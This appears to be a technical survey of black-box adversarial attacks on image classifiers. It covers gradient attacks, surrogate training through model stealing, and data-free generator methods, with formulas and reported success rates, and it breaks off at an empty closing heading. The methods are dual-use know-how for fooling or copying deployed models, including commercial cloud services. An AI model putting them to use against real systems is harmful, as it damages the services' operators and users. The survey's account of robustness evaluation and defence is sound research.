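# Surrogate-based black-box attacks on neural network classifiers, and generative surrogates as an alternative to discriminative ones

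## Attacking a classifier that can only be queried

A surrogate-based black-box attack causes a neural network, the target, to misclassify images when the attacker cannot see the network's internals. The attacker queries the target, trains a local model, the surrogate, on its outputs, and uses the surrogate to find small changes to an image that will make the target misclassify it. Most surrogates are discriminative, meaning that they take an image and return class probabilities, as the target does. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) proposes GSBA, a method that instead trains a generative surrogate to produce images close to where the target's predicted class changes.

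### Classes, margins and boundaries

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, and these scores are called the logits z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

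Suppose a classifier has three classes, and an attacker alters a photograph of a cat a little more each time:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat | 0.69 |
| Slightly altered | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | cat | 0.13 |
| Altered further | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | tie | 0 |
| Altered further still | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog | 0.22 |

The margin is the log-probability of the assigned class minus that of the next most probable class. For the original input, it is ln 0.60 − ln 0.30. Softmax divides every class's exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the margin also equals the difference between the two largest logits. The margin is zero where the two most probable classes tie, and these inputs form the decision boundary. In this example the tie is between cat and dog, but other inputs may produce ties between cat and fox or between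 dog and fox. Ten classes make 45 such pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which matters to an attacker who needs the classifier to output a particular wrong class.

### Adversarial examples and distances

An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that stays close to a correctly classified original x and receives a different label. Moraffah and Liu write the search for one as a constrained optimisation:

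minimise f(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ δ, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The function f decreases as the true class becomes less likely relative to the others. It can be, for instance, the log-probability of the true class, or that log-probability minus the highest one among the other classes. The number δ is the perturbation budget (many papers write ε), and the subscript p indicates the choice of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead minimised the distance, subject to the classifier returning a chosen wrong label.

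With a fixed budget, the attack on each image either succeeds or fails, and the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images on which it succeeds. The rate excludes images that the classifier already gets wrong because they would count as successes without any change.

Two distances are very common. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Neither matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

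A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, which makes it easy to convert between l2 and l-infinity distances. An l2 distance of 1.0, spread evenly, changes each value by 1/55.4 of its range, or about 4.6 grey levels out of 255. The same distance could also take a single value from zero to full brightness. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 grey levels, so the l2 distance can be at most 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Some papers use a threshold that grows with the image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful if the l2 distance is below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values. For 3,072 values that threshold is 1.75, almost the same as the maximum l2 distance under the 8/255 budget. A success rate is hard to interpret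 unless its distance and δ are also given.

Changes this small can change a label because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by δ, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output rises by δ·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and δ = 8/255, the output rises by about 96m, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same effect to occur, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train.

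### Gradient attacks on a known network

An attacker who holds the network's weights has white-box access and can compute gradients. The loss L(x, y) = −log p_y(x) rises as the probability of the true class y falls. Its gradient with respect to the image x gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient once:

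x′ = x + δ · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The method changes every value with a non-zero gradient by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes little compute but is crude, because the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at a distance δ from x.

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

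xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

The clip operation pulls every value back to within δ of the original and into the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved values by one grey level per step. Repeated steps succeed much more often than a single step. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks with full access to ResNet-50, a standard image network, at an l-infinity budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and BIM, also called I-FGSM, on 99.6%.

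Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually repeats the BIM step from a random starting point inside the allowed region, often from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

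The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of using up a budget. In its l2 version it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0),

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term is the amount by which t still trails the leading class, and it vanishes once t draws level. A binary search finds a small constant c that still produces a success, and a change of variables keeps every value between 0 and 1. The choice of penalty matters more than one might expect: among the seven that Carlini and Wagner compared, the resulting distances differed by a factor of about three.

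### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

An attacker with black-box access cannot see the target's weights or gradients, and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, up to some query budget. Under probability access, the target returns the probabilities of all classes, while under label access it returns only the top class. Papers call attacks that use probabilities score-based, and those that use only labels decision-based or hard-label. In the cat example, probability access shows the margin dropping from 0.69 to 0.13 after the first alteration, so the attacker knows to continue in that direction. Label access returns "cat" both times. Xu and colleagues consider label access the realistic setting, since cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the final decision.

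An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted success can be as uninteresting as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Their targeted variant of BIM alters the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and produces errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

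### Paying per image or paying once

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides black-box attacks, as is usual, into query-based and transfer-based methods. In a per-image query attack, the attacker queries the target afresh for every image. If the target returns probabilities, the obvious approach is finite differences, in which the attacker changes one value slightly, queries the target, and measures how the probabilities change. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) names ZOO as one of the best-known attacks of this type. Estimating a single gradient one value at a time takes more than 3,000 queries for a 32×32 image, so later attacks use fewer. *Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes.

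An attacker who sees only the predicted label typically starts from an image that the target already puts in another class, and bisects the line between it and the original image until they locate the decision boundary. The attacker then searches for directions from the original in which the boundary is closer. Xu and colleagues define a function that gives the distance at which the label changes in each direction, and they minimise that function over directions. Each query shows only whether one point lies across the boundary.

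The number of queries these attacks need has dropped a great deal. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the drop on ImageNet in *SurFree*. An early label-only attack needed around a million queries for one image, and later ones needed tens of thousands, then a few thousand. Their own attack uses a few hundred to a thousand. Hard cases still take more queries. Against CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, the best attack that Xu and colleagues tested succeeded on 48.7% of images with 2,000 queries each and on 78.8% with 10,000.

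In a surrogate attack the attacker pays during training and then stops. Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can run PGD or another gradient attack on it for any number of images without contacting the target, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to work on another. Moraffah and Liu stress that this is the only kind of black-box attack available when the target accepts no queries at the time of the attack. (Some authors use "surrogate" more broadly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applies it to any model whose parameters the attacker can read, including one that has never had any contact with the target.)

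Maho and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work that training a surrogate takes many queries before it yields a single adversarial example. How much this matters depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. Moraffah and Liu allow 1 million training queries. A per-image attack that uses 10,000 queries per image reaches the same total after 100 images, and one that uses 1,000 reaches it after 1,000 images, the size of the test set on which Moraffah and Liu measure success. On query count alone, their surrogate has an advantage over the 1,000-query attack only if the attacker alters more than 1,000 images, because each additional image requires no further queries.

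The two families can be combined. The 78.8% on CLIP came from a per-image attack that used two ready-made models to help choose its direction, and without them the same method reached 30.7%. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), known black-box methods generally do not guarantee that an attack will succeed.

### Generative adversarial networks

The generative surrogate in GSBA builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z, the latent input, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between them, D improving at telling real from generated images and G at producing images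 that D accepts. Formally, G minimises and D maximises

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x runs over real images and z over random latent inputs.

With unlimited capacity, the game has a known solution in which the generator's images follow the same distribution as the data and D outputs one half everywhere because it cannot tell them apart. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for global convergence do not hold for them, and the 2014 paper warned that the generator may collapse many latent inputs onto the same image.

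A trained generator is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradient descent on z to steer its output towards a given image (latent search). It can also take a class label as a second input, G(z, y), as in GSBA, which lets the attacker generate images of a particular class. However, a generator cannot classify images because it does not output class probabilities, and a GAN does not even give an explicit value for how probable an image is under its own distribution.

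### Why defenders run these attacks

Carlini and Wagner explain that a network's robustness can be evaluated by proving a lower bound, which is sound but hard, or by attacking the network to obtain an upper bound, which is of little use if the attack is weak. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks on distilled networks found adversarial examples for every image they tried. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose defences and stronger attacks get past them.

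Evaluators can use black-box attacks to estimate what an outsider could do to a deployed service. These attacks are also useful when the evaluator has the weights, because they can expose weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. On several models, for example, *Square Attack* outperformed white-box PGD.

Defenders also use attacks to train networks. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a min-max problem, an attack finds the worst allowed change to each training image, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they ran and more than 64% against black-box attacks made on other models. This gap of more than 18 points is a reason for evaluators to report both accuracies.

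## Training a surrogate on real images labelled by the target

Much of the research on training discriminative surrogates comes from work on model stealing, or model extraction, in which the attacker often just wants a free copy of a paid service. Papers on model stealing call the surrogate a substitute, a knockoff or an extracted model.

### The query-and-fit loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, describe the loop that most of these attacks follow:

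1. The attacker picks a starting set of images, usually at random.
2. The attacker queries the target with them and stores the answers.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on all the image-answer pairs collected so far.
4. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose the next images, and returns to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Because the attacker keeps every answer, an image costs one query no matter how often the surrogate trains on it.

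The loss in step 3 depends on what the target returns. Write p(x) for the target's probability vector and q(x) for the surrogate's. Under probability access, the attacker can minimise the squared distance between them,

Σₖ (qₖ(x) − pₖ(x))²,

or the cross-entropy weighted by the target's probabilities,

−Σₖ pₖ(x) log qₖ(x),

which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, use. Both losses are lowest when q = p, but they train differently. If the surrogate puts nearly all its probability on a wrong class, the squared distance is large but its gradient is close to zero, because softmax hardly responds to small changes in the logits there. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is q − p, which stays large.

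Under label access, the attacker minimises −log q_c(x), where c is the returned label. For the slightly altered cat photograph from the previous section, the target outputs 0.48 cat, 0.42 dog and 0.10 fox. Suppose the surrogate outputs 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training with probability access lowers the surrogate's cat probability towards 0.48. With label access, the attacker sees only "cat", not the margin or the runner-up class, so training raises the cat probability towards 1, further from the target's value.

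Orekondy and colleagues measured the loss on a target with 256 classes. Surrogates trained on labels alone reached 76–84% of the accuracy that full probabilities gave. The two largest probabilities were enough for 91%, and probabilities rounded to two decimals for 99%. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers and found that every one that compared the two kinds of access got better surrogates from probabilities. The gap varies enormously, though. For targets trained on CIFAR-10, they list surrogates from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) that reached 88.2% accuracy with probabilities and 53.6% with labels, both after 100,000 queries. Another attack, which reconstructs images similar to the target's training data, lost only 2.4 points of fidelity at 10,000 queries. (Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same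 label, here measured on test images.)

### Growing a seed set along the Jacobian

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with label access and hardly any data. They first tried querying with Gaussian noise, and the surrogates failed to learn. They then started from a small seed set of real images, D₀, and enlarged it in rounds:

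D_{ρ+1} = D_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓ q_c(x)) : x ∈ D_ρ }.

Here c is the label the target gave to x, and ρ is the round number. The gradient is one row of the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. In each round the attacker moves every value of every image by λ (usually 0.1), queries the target with the new images, and retrains the surrogate from scratch. This is meant to concentrate queries along directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly.

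The step resembles FGSM with the sign reversed. If λ is positive, a small step raises the surrogate's probability for class c, and so tends to move the image deeper into its class. Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates when they flipped the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that without the flips the images drift out of the valid pixel range and have to be clipped. But a flip also moves new images towards the surrogate's decision boundary. Later variants do this deliberately, by querying the target with adversarial examples made on the surrogate.

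The image set doubles each round, so n seed images require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can run σ rounds normally and then extend only κ randomly chosen images per round, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds require 2,000 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same technique to train logistic regression surrogates as well as neural networks.

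For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically. The resulting classifier, which served as the target, had 94.97% accuracy and returned only labels. They trained one surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates classified 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly. The target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second.

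These rates were measured with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, nearly ten times the 8/255 common for colour images. They also cover all 10,000 test digits, including the 5% or so that the target would presumably have misclassified anyway. In a similar experiment on a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, 22% of examples transferred at a budget of 0.25 and 85% at 0.5. Attacks through logistic regression surrogates caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

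Papernot and colleagues saw no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and transfer. They based this on three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier, where the least accurate one (60%, against 71% for the other two) transferred at least as well. However, the accuracies and transfer rates they list for nine surrogate architectures in their digit experiments have a correlation of about 0.88. Transfer ranged from 43% to 76% across those architectures, which is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that architecture has a limited impact. The best performer had the same architecture as the target.

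### Querying with unrelated photographs

Orekondy and colleagues assume an attacker who has no images like those the target was trained on and does not know what the target's classes mean. In their method, Knockoff Nets, the attacker sends the target photographs from a large public collection such as ImageNet, records the full probability vectors, and trains a surrogate on them, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

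The method was tested on four targets, which classified general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. With 60,000 photographs chosen at random from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs, the surrogates reached 81–96% of the target's accuracy. The bird classifier had 76.5% accuracy, and the surrogate trained on ImageNet photographs had 68.0%, although only about 1% of the 200 bird classes occur among the ImageNet classes. A bird classifier has to divide its probability among birds even for a photograph of a ladder, and how it does so presumably reveals something about the visual features it relies on.

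The attacker can also choose photographs adaptively, if the collection comes with labels of its own. Orekondy and colleagues arrange those labels in a tree and learn a preference H for each, drawing labels with higher preferences more often. After querying with photographs of label z, the attacker updates

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)),

where r is the reward, r̄ its recent average, π(z) the probability of drawing z, and α a step size. They tested rewards for images on which the target is certain, for answers that vary across classes, and for images on which the surrogate's loss is high.

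How much the adaptive method helps depends on the pool of images. When the pool of 2.2 million images included the target's own training data, the method brought the bird surrogate to 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries, while random choice needed 60,000. With ImageNet alone, the bird surrogate's accuracy after 60,000 queries was 69.7% with the adaptive method and 68.0% with random choice. On the eye-disease target, the adaptive method lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 44.6%. That target was confident about almost every image, so its confidence could not guide the choice of images.

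The certainty reward favours images with a large gap between the target's two highest probabilities. These images tend to lie far from the decision boundary. Rewarding uncertainty worked less well because the images that confused the target were mostly irrelevant to its task. Rewarding certainty makes sense for an attacker who wants an accurate copy, but an attacker looking for adversarial examples cares about the boundary. According to *D-ADD* (2025), this is why models copied for adversarial attacks are much less accurate than other copies.

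Knockoff Nets also relies on resources that not every attacker has. *D-ADD* describes it as a strong baseline if the query images resemble the target's training data. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarises later tests on five targets, in which the method worked well only if both target and surrogate started from pretrained weights. Still, Orekondy and colleagues used it against a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, and $30 worth of queries with face images was enough to train surrogates with 76–82% of the service's accuracy.

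### Unlabelled images and fewer queries

An attacker may have many suitable images but be able to query the target on only a few of them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, showed how much the unqueried images can improve the surrogate. They used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. MixMatch estimates a label for each unlabelled image by averaging the network's predictions over several altered copies of the image. It then sharpens the estimate, blends pairs of images and their labels, and trains the network on the blends.

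The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy. The attacker queried it with a small number of images and either trained only on those or used MixMatch with the rest of the dataset. Fidelity on test images came out as follows:

| Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000, sixteen times as many. It also did better on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where it reached 96.4% with 250 queries and ordinary training reached 94.7% with 4,000.

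The attacker in this experiment, however, had all the images in the target's own training set (50,000 for CIFAR-10) and lacked only their labels. That is an unusual advantage, and an attacker who had to gather similar images elsewhere would probably have less success.

The savings were also much smaller on ImageNet. The target was a model trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker queried it with about 130,000 ImageNet photographs. Jagielski and colleagues used a different semi-supervised technique, in which the surrogate also learns to predict how far an unlabelled image has been rotated. The technique raised top-5 fidelity, a looser measure based on the five most probable classes, from 86.4% to 88.2% for the larger of two surrogates. A network of the same design scored 85.0% when trained on ImageNet's own labels, with no queries to the target. Two competent classifiers agree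 on most images, so high fidelity alone does not mean that the attacker has learned much about the particular target.

### What later extraction work found

These experiments are seven to ten years old, and pretrained networks have since made surrogates cheaper. Zhao and colleagues train the surrogate's feature extractor on unlabelled images before sending any queries, then query the target with the images the surrogate is least certain about. On a commercial service that detects indecent images, they reached 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries costing $2.16.

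Oliynyk and colleagues tested how well an attacker can copy CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels they return, with up to 45,000 queries. The table gives fidelity for a target with 93.6% accuracy. SimpleNet is a small convolutional network trained from scratch, ResNet-18 is a larger one pretrained on ImageNet, and CINIC-10 is a harder dataset with the same ten classes.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images, SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | CINIC-10 images, ResNet-18 |
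|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| 5,000 | 73.6% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| 10,000 | 81.1% | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| 45,000 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |

The pretrained surrogate leads by more than 31 points at 1,000 queries and by 2 at 45,000. Some of that lead may come from the architecture rather than the pretraining. Using images from another dataset lowers the score by 11 points at the smallest budget and about 4 at the largest. An attacker with no suitable images can generate them, though most such attacks have used millions of queries. Among the CIFAR-10 attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues compare, the 2019 MixMatch results are still the best for budgets under 10,000 queries, though that attack had the advantage of seeing the target's output probabilities.

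They also looked at which of the target's answers a surrogate reproduces. If the target has accuracy A, and the surrogate matches a share c of its correct answers and a share w of its mistakes, then

fidelity = A·c + (1 − A)·w.

Their best surrogate of the target in the table, a pretrained ResNet-34 with 45,000 queries, had a c of 98.4% and a w of only 21.1%, for a fidelity of 93.5%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. But the formula allows fidelity to exceed the target's accuracy, since a surrogate that matched all the correct answers and the same share of mistakes would reach 95%. Their comparison includes an attack with 94.1% fidelity on a target with 93.7% accuracy. Still, surrogates clearly learn the task much better than the target's errors, and an attacker looking for adversarial examples needs to know where the target errs.

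When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked their surrogates with DeepFool, a method that looks for very small changes, only 0–16% of the adversarial examples transferred. They suspect that the changes were too small and that a stronger attack would do better. All the surrogates they tested for transfer had been trained partly on adversarial queries, so even queries aimed at the target's decision boundary did not bring the surrogate's boundary close enough to it for most changes of that size to transfer.

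Transfer results are hard to compare across papers. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, because the attackers' data, access and budgets differed. They left out papers that report only transfer, including many on attacks designed to produce adversarial examples, and recommended that such papers also report accuracy and fidelity.

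## Using a generator to make the training queries

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a generator to make them. The surrogate is still discriminative, and the attacker trains and attacks it as before. The generator only supplies queries, so the attacker can discard it once the surrogate is trained. These are known as data-free attacks.

Random noise is a poor substitute for such a generator. In *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), a surrogate trained by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise reached about a tenth of the classifier's accuracy, which is roughly chance for ten classes. An ordinary GAN would make better images, but its discriminator needs real ones for comparison, so an attacker without real images has to train the generator on some other signal.

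### A game over disagreement

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, were the first to train a surrogate for adversarial attacks without any real images. Their signal is the disagreement between the two classifiers. With T(x) for the target's output, S(x) for the surrogate's and x = G(z) for a generated image, the game is

max over G, min over S, of d(T(x), S(x)).

The distance d is the cross-entropy under label access and the Euclidean distance under probability access. Each round of training updates the surrogate to better match the target's outputs on the current images, then updates the generator to produce images on which the two models still differ.

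Nothing in this game keeps the images varied, and a generator could do well with many near-copies of one image that the surrogate gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the generator a separate branch of layers for each class and added a second term to its loss:

exp(−d(T(x), S(x))) + α · CE(S(x), n), where x = G(z, n).

Here n is a randomly drawn class, CE is the cross-entropy and α is 0.2. The first term shrinks as the disagreement grows. The second is small when the surrogate assigns the image to class n. Ideally the target would classify the image instead, but the gradient would then have to pass through the target's weights, which the attacker can't see. Zhou and colleagues use the surrogate because, they argue, it comes to resemble the target during training, although it does not resemble it at the start.

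On MNIST, 96.4% of untargeted BIM examples succeeded when the surrogate was trained on the target's output probabilities, and 64.6% when it was trained on the target's predicted labels. With a surrogate trained on MNIST itself, which needed no queries, 85.7% succeeded. The changes to the images were large, with an average l2 distance of about 4.8, or about 44 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. Zhou and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, which misclassified 98.35% of their examples.

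### Estimating gradients through the target

The disagreement between the surrogate and the target depends on both networks' outputs for the image. The attacker can compute how the surrogate's output changes with the image, but not how the target's does. MAZE and a similar method, DFME, use extra queries to estimate how the target's output changes.

In MAZE the surrogate minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability vectors, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), with p for the target and q for the surrogate. The generator maximises the same quantity. Estimating the gradient directly for the generator's weights would be very expensive, because there are millions of them. Kariyappa and colleagues instead estimate it for the image, which has only 3,072 values on CIFAR-10. They then use ordinary backpropagation to carry it through the generator, whose weights the attacker has:

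∇_θ L = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓL.

To estimate ∇ₓL, the attacker can shift the image slightly along m random directions u₁, …, uₘ of length one and see how the loss changes:

∇ₓL ≈ (N/m) Σⱼ uⱼ · [L(x + εuⱼ) − L(x)] / ε,

where N is the number of values in the image and ε is a small step. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), DFME uses forward differences of this type. Each image costs m + 1 queries, one for the image and one for each shifted copy. The factor N/m is there because a random direction captures on average only 1/N of the gradient's squared length.

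Such an estimate is very noisy. With ten directions and 3,072 values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(10/3,072), or 0.06. Training can still make progress because all the images update the same generator weights, so the errors partly cancel. But the method needs access to output probabilities, since a tiny shift in the image almost never changes the label.

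Kariyappa and colleagues tested MAZE on four image datasets, and its surrogates reached 91–99% of the target's accuracy. In the same tests, Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian method reached 13–69% and Knockoff Nets reached 52–97%, although both had real images. A variant of MAZE given 100 of the target's training images reached 97–100% and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), which introduced DFME, replaced the KL divergence with the sum of absolute differences between the logits, because the divergence's gradient shrinks as the surrogate improves. If q differs from p by a small error e, the divergence is roughly ½ Σₖ eₖ²/pₖ, so its gradient shrinks in proportion to the error. The generator then gets hardly any signal when the remaining disagreements are hardest to find. The new loss's gradient does not shrink in this way, and surrogates trained with it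 were significantly more accurate. *MEGEX* (2021) notes that the attacker has to reconstruct the target's logits, which the target's probabilities determine up to a shared constant.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes how later methods mostly avoid estimating the target's gradient. DisGUIDE, for example, trains two or more surrogates and rewards the generator for images on which they disagree. If two surrogates give different labels, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the image is worth querying. Training the generator then requires no queries to the target, and the attack needs only the target's labels.

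### Aiming the queries at the decision boundary

*Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) keeps DaST's two loss terms and adds two more for variety. One rewards images from which another network can recover the random vector and the class, so different inputs must produce different images. The other rewards images of different classes for producing dissimilar outputs from the surrogate. Rewarding disagreement does not by itself place queries near the target's decision boundary, so Wang and colleagues also run PGD on the surrogate to alter each generated image, and query the target with the altered images too. These additional queries lie near the surrogate's decision boundary.

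The boundary queries helped less than the variety terms. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the success rate of untargeted attacks with access to the target's output probabilities rose from 8.3% for a plain generator to 35.5% for the full method. Better control of the class accounted for 13.1 points of the gain, the two variety terms for 9.9, and the boundary queries for 4.2. On MNIST, the boundary queries added 3.5 points.

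Wang and colleagues found that surrogates trained on the target's own training images did worse than surrogates trained on generated ones. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack success rates were 23.2% with real training images and 42.3% with generated ones. They attribute the difference to the limited number and variety of real images. A generator can keep producing new images, so training with one probably also took many more queries.

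Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, argue that pushing the classes apart is a mistake, because it moves the queries away from the boundary. In their method, ST-Data, the generator has an inter-class similarity loss, which for an image x made for class k is based on

maxᵢ≠ₖ sᵢ(x) − sₖ(x),

where s are the surrogate's logits. If the surrogate assigns x to class k, this is the margin with its sign reversed. The loss is the size of its average over a batch, so minimising it moves the images towards the surrogate's decision boundary. (Moraffah and Liu use the same loss in GSBA.) A cross-entropy term meanwhile favours images that the surrogate still assigns to class k.

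A generator could place all its cat images near the boundary with dogs and neglect the boundaries with other classes. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues take a group of cat images, total the surrogate's probabilities for each of the other classes, and penalise the standard deviation of those totals. The penalty is lowest when the totals are equal. They also give the generator a GAN discriminator, trained on about 4,000 photographs of birds or places that are almost unrelated to the target's classes. The generator's loss has no term for disagreement with the target, so training the generator needs no gradient through the target.

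These changes made a much larger difference. Against a CIFAR-10 target with label access, untargeted success changed as follows:

| Parts of the generator's loss | Untargeted success |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 10.2% |
| With the discriminator | 24.7% |
| With the discriminator and either the similarity or the diversity loss | 46.3–50.2% |
| With all of them | 75.0% |

Access to probabilities raised the last figure only to 77.5%. The method depends on real photographs, so it is not strictly data-free, but the photographs alone were not enough. When Sun and colleagues used 4,000 photographs of places as queries in Knockoff Nets, the success rate was 16.9%.

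In *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) abandoned the min-max game. Later authors call their method DFTA or TEBA. Zhang and colleagues train the generator to produce images that the surrogate puts in randomly drawn classes, and to spread each batch evenly across the classes. They restart the generator from random weights in every epoch so that it cannot keep producing one type of image for long.

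The surrogate's loss accounts for the decision boundary by giving some images more weight. An image counts double if the surrogate and target label it differently, since it then lies between their boundaries. It also gets extra weight if a PGD example made from it using the surrogate gets the same label from both models, which suggests that the two boundaries are already close there. Checking this requires another query to the target.

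Untargeted PGD succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 250,000 label queries. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Success fell from 99.3% to 93.8% without the even spread of classes, to 96.0% without the double weight for disagreements, and to 97.3% without the weight for transferring examples. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, varying the queries mattered more than focusing on the boundary, though success this close to 100% left little room to measure either effect.

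Their surrogates were much less accurate than these success rates suggest. After 60,000 queries, attacks succeeded on 98.0% of images, while the surrogate classified only 61.9% correctly. DFME reached a similar success rate, 97.8%, after about 4 million queries, with a surrogate that was 43.9% accurate. An attacker can apparently fool the target almost every time with a surrogate that misclassifies more than half of the test images.

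*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes DFHL-RS, an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels. The method generates images near the decision boundary and reuses them to make fewer queries.

### What the queries cost

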